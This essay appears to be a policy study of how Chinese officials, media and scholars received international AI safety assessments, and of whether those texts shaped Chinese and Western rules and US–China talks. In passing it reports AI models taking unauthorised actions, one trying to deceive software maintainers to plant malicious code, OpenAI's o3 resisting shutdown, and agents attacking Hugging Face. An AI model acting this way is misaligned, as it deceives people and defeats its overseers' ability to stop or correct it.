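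One political finding is also surprisingly pointed for a panel with Chinese and Russian members. The panel cites a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. The panel softens this in the heading, where state media control "might" shape a model's answers, and names no government in the passage. But a panel trying only to avoid offending Beijing would not have included the finding. The disclaimer may have helped, since it lets Song and Wang belong to the panel without being held responsible for that finding.

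### The Chinese wording

Chinese readers received less of this detail. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched its *Preliminary Report*, the full text was available only in English and French, with an executive summary in all six official UN languages. The summary warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, but it omits two of the most specific passages in the full text, the study of media control and the range of economic forecasts. Arabic, Russian and Spanish readers also lacked the full text, so the cause was probably the cost or speed of translation. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary published five days after the launch, begins its subtitle with the word "Consensus".

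Even an accurate translation can change what a term covers. Chinese writers usually translate "loss of control" as shikong (失控), an everyday word also used for a skidding car or an epidemic. The word does not imply that control is gone for good. Zhang Bo's 2022 remark that people had already lost control of neural networks is a reasonable use of the phrase in this looser sense, but it would be false under either of the Report's definitions.

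"Red line" has the opposite problem, because the Chinese term, hongxian (红线), can be more exact than the English one. China's best-known red line is a minimum of 1.8 billion mu of farmland, about 120 million hectares. A Chinese official may therefore expect a red line to come with a figure and an agency to enforce it, while an English-speaking reader may think of a diplomatic warning.

The organisers of any of these documents could test whether contributors understand its terms the same way. They could give Chinese and Western contributors ten short scenarios, each in the contributor's own language, and ask which ones count as loss of control. If the two groups gave similar answers, that would suggest they share a working understanding of the term even though its definition is imprecise.

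### When "experts disagree" is a finding

Defenders of the documents can reply that "experts disagree" is itself a precise statement, which a good survey could refute. It contradicts both the claim that no serious scientist worries about loss of control and the claim that all of them do. If the evidence allows opposite conclusions, a more definite sentence would be less accurate.

The Report explains what the experts disagree about, which is a good defence against the charge of vagueness, but it would be better with numbers. Surveys of AI researchers have produced estimates of catastrophic risk. Their questions are contested, but the Report could have given the range of estimates along with the objections. Its treatment of economic forecasts shows that a joint document can do this.

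Defenders can also point to sentences that already look out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the length of tasks AI agents can handle on their own had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. In July the panel gave a doubling time of four to seven months. The Report also states in a heading that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible". Writers who wanted only to avoid contradiction would not have written that, and the agent attacks of that summer put it in doubt.

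Most of the precise figures, though, come from individual studies. Scientists can accept a study's findings and disagree completely about what a government should conclude from them, so a text full of numbers may still contain little shared judgement.

The vague passages do not closely match the disagreements between China and the West either. Western experts disagree among themselves about how likely a loss of control is, so a vague sentence on the subject would be just as useful in a document with no Chinese contributors. The clearest exception is misalignment, because the Report's definition leaves open whose intentions a system should serve, and the Chinese state and Western liberals disagree about that more than engineers do.

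### Which passages pass

| Document | Passage | Excludes a serious view? | Number or threshold? | Records dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Report | Current systems cannot cause a loss of control | Yes | No | Partly |
| 2026 Report | Experts disagree about its likelihood | Yes | No | Yes, with sources |
| 2026 Report | Definition of misalignment | Barely | No | No |
| Singapore 2026 | Define red lines for loss of control | Barely | No | No |
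| Singapore 2026 | Hacking abilities will spread and cause disruption | Yes | Rough deadline | No |
| UN panel | Risk of losing control grows significantly | Partly | No | No |
| UN panel | Economic forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN panel | Media control and models' answers | Yes | Yes, the study's sample | No |

None of the three documents passes the ranking test. The passages that do best on the other tests describe what systems could do at a given date, what a study found or how far forecasts differ. Agreement on these points mostly does not depend on vague wording. It does on the questions a government would need to answer before it could write a rule: how likely a loss of control is, whose intentions count, what level of danger is too high and which problem comes first. Chinese and Western contributors may agree on some of those answers, as the Beijing red lines suggest, but their signatures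 on these texts are not evidence that they do.

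## How Chinese officials and media received the Report

No Chinese ministry appears to have publicly endorsed or criticised either full edition of the Report. Most of the reaction on record comes from a few people at Tsinghua and Fudan universities. Otherwise, Chinese readers could find mainly translations and press material that originated abroad.

### Endorsement, news and reprints

Foreign journalists gave a different impression of Beijing's position. When the first full edition came out in January 2025, a news story in Carrier Management (2025), an American trade magazine for insurers, described it as "backed by 30 countries including the U.S. and China". Those governments had only nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The British government's Chinese translation of the executive summary uses the more exact word 提名 (tímíng, "nominate").

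The Chinese press release for the 2026 edition, which the Hong Kong newspaper am730 reprinted from a commercial distribution service, was less careful. Its last paragraph says the Report has the panel's beishu (背書), which means "endorsement" and is stronger than the English "backed by", although the panel had given only technical feedback.

The 2026 release quotes Bengio and a British minister, Kanishka Narayan, but no Chinese contributor, and it does not mention China. The British release of May 2024 had quoted Zeng and Andrew Yao. An editor in Beijing looking for a Chinese angle on the 2026 release would have had to search the list of contributors. The release also leaves loss of control out of its main points, so am730 covered deepfakes and hacking but not that risk.

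Fxbaogao, a mainland document-sharing site, hosts the 2026 edition and wrongly lists the British government, which only commissioned the Report, as its author. Reposts like this make the Report easier to find in China, but they don't show what anyone there thought of it.

The largest gap is in original news coverage. Neither Xinhua nor Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, appears to have run its own story on either edition. It is less clear whether People's Daily or Global Times did. Chinese outlets also publish a great deal on the messaging app WeChat, where outside search engines find little.

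Even complete silence from Chinese officials and media would be poor evidence that they rejected the Report. The 2025 edition came out on 29 January, the first day of the Chinese New Year holiday, in a week when DeepSeek dominated AI news. The holiday would not explain silence about the 2026 edition, which came out almost two weeks before the holiday began.

British sponsorship is not a sufficient explanation either, because Chinese state media do use British findings. In August 2026 Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, ran *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (Cao, 2026), an article on AI systems that had exceeded their limits. It reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which also houses the Report's secretariat, had found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the worst case, the AI tried to deceive a software project's maintainers so that it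 could plant malicious code. However, these findings were about American models, and a Chinese newspaper may be more willing to print them than a general review that also covers Chinese models.

Officials have also been willing to appear at events where the Report was presented. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, Bengio presented the interim edition at a forum that Concordia AI organised. Zhuang Mudi, deputy secretary-general of the city government, opened the forum and referred to the Bletchley Declaration and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. His presence suggests that the authorities had no objection to the Report, but an official can open a forum without endorsing what its speakers present.

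### Fu Ying and Bengio in Paris

The fullest Chinese response came from Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to London who now works at Tsinghua. On 10 February 2025, she and Bengio spoke on the same panel at an event alongside the Paris summit. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for a "very, very long" document and said that the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and that she had not finished it.

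The BBC's reporter took this as poking fun. It also suggests that someone was interested enough in the Report's contents to translate far more than the executive summary within 12 days of publication. It is unclear who translated it or for which readers.

Fu Ying and Bengio disagreed most clearly about open-source models. Fu argued that openness was the most effective way to prevent harm because it gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She added that secrecy at the largest companies "makes people nervous". Bengio replied that open models are also available to criminals, but conceded that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

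They can both be right. Anyone can test a model they have downloaded, so outsiders may find a flaw that its developer missed. With ordinary software, the developer then releases a fix and most users install it. An AI developer can also release a corrected model, but a criminal who prefers the flawed one can keep using it. Fu Ying's argument is therefore stronger for accidental faults, which users want fixed, than for deliberate misuse.

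Her side gained another argument in 2026. Cao reports that Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own hardware to help stop an attack by OpenAI's agents. A company under attack can use such a model without sending sensitive data to an outside supplier or asking its permission. Attackers can also use open-weight models without a supplier's permission, as Bengio had warned.

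Fu Ying regretted that relations between China and the United States were "falling in the wrong direction" while the science advanced. In *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, a report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Zhao quotes her as saying that people could always find a way to control the machine if the two countries worked together. If they could not cooperate, she feared the machine would probably win. The BBC reports no reply from Bengio on this point, but he makes much the same appeal himself.

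*Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the centre for international security (CISS) at her own university, Tsinghua, gives a warmer account than the BBC's. In it she says the Report "received much attention in China", though neither account gives an example. She singles out the Report's conclusion that the choices of societies and governments will determine how AI turns out. Both accounts may describe the same conversation fairly, since the BBC had reason to emphasise the friction and Tsinghua had reason to emphasise the courtesy.

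Fu Ying, who has long experience of Chinese diplomacy, repeated the remark 11 days after the panel. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), she also wrote that leading Chinese scientists are "broadly aligned" with their foreign peers on AI safety. The only evidence she offered was their close contact, which is what the sceptics complain about.

Her list of concerns differs from the Report's. She says people in China think about AI safety on two levels, harm from today's applications and the risks of future AI. She adds a third, geopolitical interference, meaning mostly American efforts to hold back Chinese technology. The Report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects, and an export control on chips does not obviously belong in any of these categories.

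The two Tsinghua texts also differ in one phrase. In the account of her remarks, China pays close attention to discussions of "AGI risks", meaning risks from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. The article instead has "the risks of generative AI", which usually refers to systems such as chatbots and image generators. An editor may have expanded the abbreviation wrongly, but someone who read only the article would not know that she had mentioned the more distant risks of AGI.

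Her comments count as expert commentary because she no longer held office. But a retired vice minister is unlikely to stray far from the official line in public, so her politeness is weak evidence that Beijing saw no need to attack the Report.

### How Chinese institutes used the findings

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have written the most favourable Chinese assessment of the Report. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Trends in Global AI Governance), Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) call the January 2025 edition a landmark of cooperation between scientists at a time when governments were giving safety less priority. They hope that technical work on tests, risk frameworks and incident reporting will narrow countries' differences over risk and let them start cooperating on less politically sensitive issues.

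The Fudan team also uses the 2026 edition as evidence when discussing how AI could escape human control. They cite the Report's finding that agents can complete programming tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and its warning that people may be unable to step in before an agent's failure does harm. The same team treats the United Nations as the main channel for governance, so at least some Chinese scholars see no conflict between valuing the Report and preferring the UN.

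Liu and Yuan (2026), two research assistants at the same Fudan centre, wrote about the 2026 edition alone in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. On the English page, which has two short paragraphs and a link to the original on WeChat, they describe the edition as "another comprehensive summary document" and ask whether people have become safer since the previous one, but do not answer the question.

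In January 2026 the government institute CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a study of AI safety governance. Its chapter on global developments covers the UN panel, the Singapore Consensus and the statements that Bengio and Yao signed in Venice and Shanghai, but it does not mention the Report, which had been out for a year.

CAICT evidently knew Bengio's work, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why its chapter doesn't rely on the Report. The chapter deals mainly with meetings, rules and commitments, where a review of research fits poorly. CAICT took its evidence about dangerous behaviour directly from foreign laboratories and research groups. A Chinese state institute can therefore take the same risks seriously without relying on the Report.

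Relying on the original studies can give officials an incomplete picture of a risk. For example, CAICT and the Fudan team both describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down. CAICT reports that it did so in seven of 100 tests, while Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan report 79%. The figures are compatible, because the researchers in CAICT's example had told the model to allow the shutdown, whereas the Fudan figure comes from tests without such an instruction. But an official who read only one of the two documents would get a very different idea of the danger from one who read only the other. A shared assessment can compare such results and explain the difference for both countries.

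### Coverage of the UN panel

Chinese state media gave the UN Scientific Panel much more attention than the Report, starting before the panel had any members. On 6 February 2026, three days after the Report's second edition appeared, China Daily published *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026). Zhang Linghan, a dean at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper that the panel would give policymakers an objective and scientifically rigorous evaluation of AI. She also expected it to help coordinate a response to a global AI crisis. China Daily was evidently interested in scientific assessments of AI that week, so it may have given the panel more attention because the UN's announcement named two Chinese scientists and the Report's press release named none.

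Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the panel's first report in English and Chinese in July. The English story quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, on the growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. He adds that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. The Chinese story omits Bengio and the point about deception, but it includes the panel's warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks could have catastrophic consequences.

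Xinhua chose a different emphasis in November, when the panel released its second thematic brief a day before the AI safety summit in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) opens with the finding that countries can also use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and raises the need for guardrails on frontier models in the fifth paragraph.

This emphasis suits Beijing. Chinese companies supply many of the open-weight models that such countries would adapt, and American export controls make it harder for China to compete at the frontier. Xinhua's editors may have chosen the finding for that reason, but the panel itself may have put it first, and a single English-language story is not enough to show a policy. Xinhua's choice would look deliberate if the brief's own summary and other news agencies' reports led with guardrails.

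The UN panel also gets more coverage than the Report for ordinary reasons. Xinhua routinely files stories from UN headquarters, and the panel's July report came out days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. The Report has no permanent press corps and no Chinese institution to launch it, so it has to attract coverage anew each year. Political preference for the UN probably contributes too, but the coverage alone does not show how much.

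Fudan's centre showed a similar difference. It published a long, favourable commentary on the UN report within five days, with a photograph of the panel's two Chinese members, but took three weeks to publish Liu and Yuan's shorter piece on the Report. The Chinese New Year holiday accounts for part of the delay. The difference in length may also be smaller than it appears on the English pages, since Liu and Yuan's original is on WeChat.

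### Criticism from Chinese scholars

Detailed criticism of the Report by Chinese scholars is hard to find. Fu Ying's remarks about its length and about open models come closest. Bengio answered her point about open models in Paris. The shorter updates that his team began publishing that October partly address her point about length, although the team published them for other reasons.

Fudan University's centre raises a more serious objection in commentary on the UN panel. It points out that the panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and an American foundation, the Omidyar Network, and says that such support must bring shared ownership and transparent governance as well as agendas. Otherwise, it fears, global governance will reflect only the concerns of the most advanced players. The centre does not apply this criticism to the Report, but it would be stronger there, because one rich country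 commissioned the Report and helps run its secretariat. The Report's defenders can answer that Bengio, not the British government, has the final say over the text. That protects the findings more than the choice of subjects, and the 2026 edition dropped the section on the global divide in AI research, which matters most to poorer countries.

Chinese scholars could also object that the Report concentrates on the dangers of AI and gives little weight to the danger of going without it. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told Guangming Daily that in the age of AI, a failure to develop is itself the greatest threat to anquan. She was discussing governance in general, not the Report, and added that development cannot last if countries neglect safety. Bengio's team openly limits its work to risks and ways of reducing them, which lets it examine the evidence more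 closely. But officials who share Xiao's view will need another source on AI's benefits before they can decide what to do. The Fudan commentary praises the UN panel for covering both risks and benefits.

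## Whether the agreement reaches policy

A government can ignore a document that its own scientists helped to write. The best place to look for the shared texts' influence on Chinese policy is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 issued in September 2024 and revised a year later. The revised version, Framework 2.0, covers loss of control, weapons and open-weight models, as the Report and the Singapore Consensus do, but this overlap doesn't prove that it drew on them. The Framework is also guidance, so revising it doesn't necessarily change what companies have to do.

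### What Framework 2.0 is

TC260 published Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025 with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which guided the project. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's acknowledgements also list government-linked technical bodies, research laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

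No company has to follow the framework. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compare it to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the American agency NIST. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

The drafters pair nearly 30 risks with technical countermeasures and sort the risks into three classes. Some are inherent in the technology, such as faulty training data. Others come from its use, such as help for criminals. The third class, new in version 2.0, covers wider effects on society, such as falling demand for labour. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, notes that the framework otherwise kept its structure of principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines.

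### What changed from version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already covered loss of control, listing a future risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Version 2.0 gives the subject more prominence. Its new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. Version 2.0 also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025).

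Version 1.0 warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and asked developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. The second version repeats that request and adds that terrorists might get the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Filtering the training data would not prevent this, because the model can retrieve documents it was not trained on.

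The treatment of open-weight models changed most. Version 1.0 mentioned only that flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it. Version 2.0 adds that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They find the remedy unsatisfying, since the drafters ask only for better assessment of how flaws spread. That does not address criminals who retrain a sound model for a harmful purpose. The hostile retraining tests in the 2026 Singapore text are meant to cover that case.

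The drafters also expanded the first version's brief call to grade AI systems by risk. The grade now depends on how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. A capable model used in hospitals nationwide would rank above a simple chatbot in a game. Each industry's regulators are supposed to adapt the scheme, which Sheehan and Singer consider rather general and "a bit bureaucratic".

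### Four signs of influence

Four kinds of evidence could link these passages to the shared documents: terms used in both, the order in which they appeared, people involved in both, and citations. Each is weak evidence on its own and can be misleading.

Shared terms are the easiest evidence to find that the agreement reaches policy, but also the weakest. Framework 2.0's passage on weapons uses "loss of control over knowledge" to describe the risk that dangerous knowledge will reach terrorists. A word search would match this phrase with the Report's chapter on loss of control, which is about AI systems that escape human direction.

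Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024, well before the first full edition of the Report and the Singapore Consensus, so neither can have brought the idea of loss of control into Chinese guidance. The interim edition, published almost four months before Version 1.0, could have, and so could the Beijing red lines of March 2024. The red lines are the closer match because, like Version 1.0, they name copying and the pursuit of power.

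Some of the language is older than any of these texts. In September 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, a committee of experts appointed by the Chinese government issued ethical norms for AI. Under the norms, people may halt an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control.

The committee's chairman was Xue Lan, who later signed the Venice statement and joined the Singapore steering committee. His career shows why the third sign can mislead. When the same person works on a national policy and a joint document, either can influence the other, and here the Chinese policy came first. Similarly, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to Framework 2.0 in 2025, but their staff joined the Singapore discussions only in 2026, so they cannot have brought ideas from those discussions into the framework.

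A citation would be stronger evidence, but Chinese policy documents seldom credit foreign research, so the lack of one means little. Version 2.0 does state that TC260 created the first version to implement China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

The table compares six passages in Framework 2.0 with the nearest earlier ones.

| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Nearest joint text | Nearest earlier Chinese text |
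|---|---|---|
| People keep the final decision at critical stages | Interim Report, May 2024: society might no longer be able to constrain AI agents | Ethical norms, 2021: AI must always remain under human control |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | Singapore Consensus, May 2025: research on off-switches | Ethical norms, 2021: people may halt a system at any time |
| Keep weapons data out of training | Beijing red lines, March 2024: no substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Version 1.0: the same request |
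| Criminals can train malicious models from open ones | Report, January 2025: open-weight models can be misused after release | Version 1.0: only flaws passed on from base models |
| Grade systems by intelligence, use and scale | Singapore Consensus, May 2025: research on estimating how severe a harm would be | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023: test AI according to its level of risk |
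| AI reduces demand for labour | Report, January 2025: a section on jobs | Version 1.0: a vague reference to changing views of employment |

Four of the six warnings have a clear Chinese precedent. The warning about criminals and open models has no clear precedent, and the warning about labour has only a faint one, so these two are the most likely to reflect the Report's influence. But both also have an obvious domestic explanation. For example, Chinese developers released many powerful open models between the two versions, and TC260 could have noticed them without a foreign assessment.

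### Imported ideas or domestic priorities

Some Chinese experts see international ideas in the framework. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that version 2.0 had brought existential risks, such as uncontrollable AI and AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, into policy considerations. An expert quoted by China Daily said that China was "further aligning with international norms" and responding to concepts such as "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good". Wang's commentary on the regulator's website included the long-term survival of humanity among the framework's aims, a phrase that would fit easily into a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

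The China Daily quotation is weaker evidence for this reading than it appears. European officials had been using "trustworthy AI" since 2019, and AI for Good is the name of a UN summit, so neither phrase is distinctive of the Report or the Singapore Consensus. The expert may be right that Chinese drafters follow international discussions, but that does not show that they follow these two documents.

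Sheehan and Singer judge that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience. The regulator released version 2.0 during a national cybersecurity week, the week before the UN General Assembly met, and at the UN China instead presented a separate, vaguer initiative on spreading the use of AI. The first version had also led quickly to Chinese technical standards, which a purely diplomatic text would not have done. Still, China published official English translations of both versions, and the drafters call for some international cooperation, such as sharing information about threats.

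On the domestic reading, Beijing has its own reasons to worry about loss of control. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. Beijing also wants its AI industry to keep growing, and CAICT argues in the preface to its January 2026 study that China can sustain this growth only by building safety into it. Someone who accepts this argument will want reliable off-switches even without the influence of foreign research.

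The evidence best fits a combination of the two readings. By 2024, researchers in many countries shared the idea of an AI that copies itself and seeks power. Chinese drafters probably drew on that shared idea, perhaps with the help of the Chinese scientists who had just signed the Beijing red lines. The choice of remedies and the order of priorities seem to have originated in China. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change.

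### From guidance to binding rules

Guidance becomes binding in China through several steps. TC260 first lists the technical standards that a framework would need, and experts from companies and institutes then draft them. Most national standards are only recommended, but a regulator can make one compulsory or require companies to follow it to get a licence.

The committee published a draft list of standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework. Rules that took effect that September require companies to label much AI-generated content in a prescribed visible form and record its origin in the file's metadata. This duty is only partly new, since China had required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023, before work on the Report began.

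Risk grading could matter more for frontier AI. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for classifying and grading risks. If a regulator ties duties to the higher grades, a developer might have to run particular tests or delay a release because its model is very capable.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. This gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules, but the article places these duties on the state and sets no test that developers must pass.

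Chinese developers therefore have more duties than before, mostly concerning content and users. Since August 2023, companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The labelling rules add duties on marking and metadata. The ban on AI partners for minors, which Concordia AI's newsletter reported, addresses emotional dependence on humanlike systems, a concern also raised in Framework 2.0. None of these rules requires developers to check whether their models would resist shutdown or help someone make a pathogen, so Tencent and DeepSeek went beyond the rules when they brought in outside testers in the autumn of 2026.

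### The Report in Western rules

The result in Europe is mixed on the same four signs. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assess four risks before they put their most capable models on the market: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Apart from radiological and nuclear weapons, these are the risks on which Chinese evaluations and the Report can be compared.

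Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk while his team was finishing the first full edition of the Report. Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the interim and January 2025 editions, was one of the group's vice-chairs. Their work on each project very likely influenced their work on the other.

The Report may have influenced how the code's drafters described the risks and what they asked companies to do about them, but it was not the source of the list of risks. The introductory part of the AI Act already named weapons, cyberattack, problems of human control and models that copy themselves, and the European Parliament approved that text in March 2024, two months before the Report's interim edition.

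The Report has a more direct connection to policy in California. In June 2025, a group of experts appointed by the governor published a report on frontier AI policy that cites the Report's first full edition. State officials then presented the frontier AI law of September 2025 as building on the group's recommendations. The Report was one source among many, so this shows only that it contributed to the advice. Still, readers can trace the Report to the advice and the advice to the law, which they cannot do for the Chinese framework.

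The AI Act may also require Chinese companies to assess loss-of-control risks before any Chinese law does. It applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign the code.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The dialogue that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 could use a shared assessment directly. Their one earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years passed without another official round. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing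 in May 2026.

Trade negotiators are in charge of the dialogue this time. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set it up within the trade talks of 20 to 23 September and held a first exchange. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements that followed, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls it AI. Neither announcement's passage on the dialogue mentions the Report, the Singapore Consensus or the UN panel, nor does the ministry's account.

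An assessment would have been useful because the two sides still lack common definitions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the November round should begin with how to classify and grade risks, including which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. It argues that the two countries cannot coordinate until they agree on this. Its language of classes and grades is closer to that of Framework 2.0 than to that of the Report. If the account reflects official thinking, Chinese negotiators may bring their own grading system to the talks.

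The incident channel makes this a practical problem. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The Report's definition of loss of control would not settle this, because an official who waited until there was no clear path to regaining control would use the channel too late. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, proposed an earlier trigger, when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that the two governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents to them.

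Bessent came closest to the scientists' work on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Singapore texts and the comparison of Chinese and British tests would be relevant to such an exchange, but no scientific document appears in the published account of his remarks.

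After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This extends an earlier agreement between the two countries to limit the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the new agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

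Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The phrase is poor evidence that the scientists' warnings had recently influenced him, because the ethical norms of 2021 contain nearly the same words.

According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, the Chinese and US governments set 27 November for the next round of talks. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article published on 24 November by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would take the talks beyond exchanging views and would require thresholds that the shared texts leave undefined.

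### What would prove transmission

TC260's standard on grading may provide the most accessible evidence. When Chinese committees publish a draft national standard for comment, they usually include a note on how they prepared it and which documents they consulted. A note listing the Report or the Singapore Consensus would be direct evidence that the drafters had used it. Comments from contributing organisations would be better still, because they could show who proposed a passage and whether it was in an earlier draft.

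Failing that, a researcher could look for distinctive wording or an unusual error that a Chinese standard shares with the 2026 Report. General terms such as "human control" have too many possible sources. Stronger evidence would be a standard that repeated the Report's definition of loss of control as a state in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The researcher would also need to check Chinese texts from before 2026, in case the Report's wording came from them.

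Interviews with drafters could help show whether the agreement influenced policy, though officials may prefer to say an idea originated in China, and the scientists who advise them have reasons to exaggerate their influence. Two drafters who separately named the same meeting or document would be more convincing than one adviser claiming credit.

A phrase from the shared documents could appear in policy without changing anyone's conduct. There would be stronger evidence of a change if a regulator required a test that Chinese developers had not previously run, for a risk the documents describe, and was willing to delay a model that failed. Similar evidence would exist if the two governments adopted a definition from one of the documents for their incident channel and then used the channel when a system met the definition.

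## The UN Scientific Panel's first year

Unlike the Report and the Singapore Consensus, the UN Scientific Panel has a fixed place on governments' calendar. Under resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted in August 2025, the panel must present an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It can also issue shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its work should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and may not cover military uses of AI.

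### Who sits on the panel and who controls the text

The Secretary-General recommended the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them as a single list for three years, until February 2029. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows that they come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most of any country.

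Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a 2026 press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance. The text therefore doesn't need governments' approval, unlike an IPCC summary.

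Governments have more influence over what the panel studies next than over its findings. They appoint the members, and the panel has said it will take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". A government cannot delete a finding it dislikes, but it can press for the next brief to cover something else. In his remarks to the panel's first meeting in March 2026, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres called the mandate "intentionally broad" and left the members to set their own priorities and working methods.

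### The American objection

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

The American representative, who had asked for the vote, objected on grounds of sovereignty. According to the United Nations, she called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the organisation should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

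An American official could strengthen this case by pointing out that Americans hold only two of the panel's 40 seats. According to figures the panel cites, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. The official could add that countries that build no frontier models would lose little from rules that slowed frontier development. A UN assessment would give those countries a common basis for demanding such rules, even if the panel had no power to regulate.

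Parts of the July report lend this some support. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for cross-border risks of this scale, and it calls a UN platform a promising option for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Both statements are close to Beijing's position, and neither is a scientific finding about AI.

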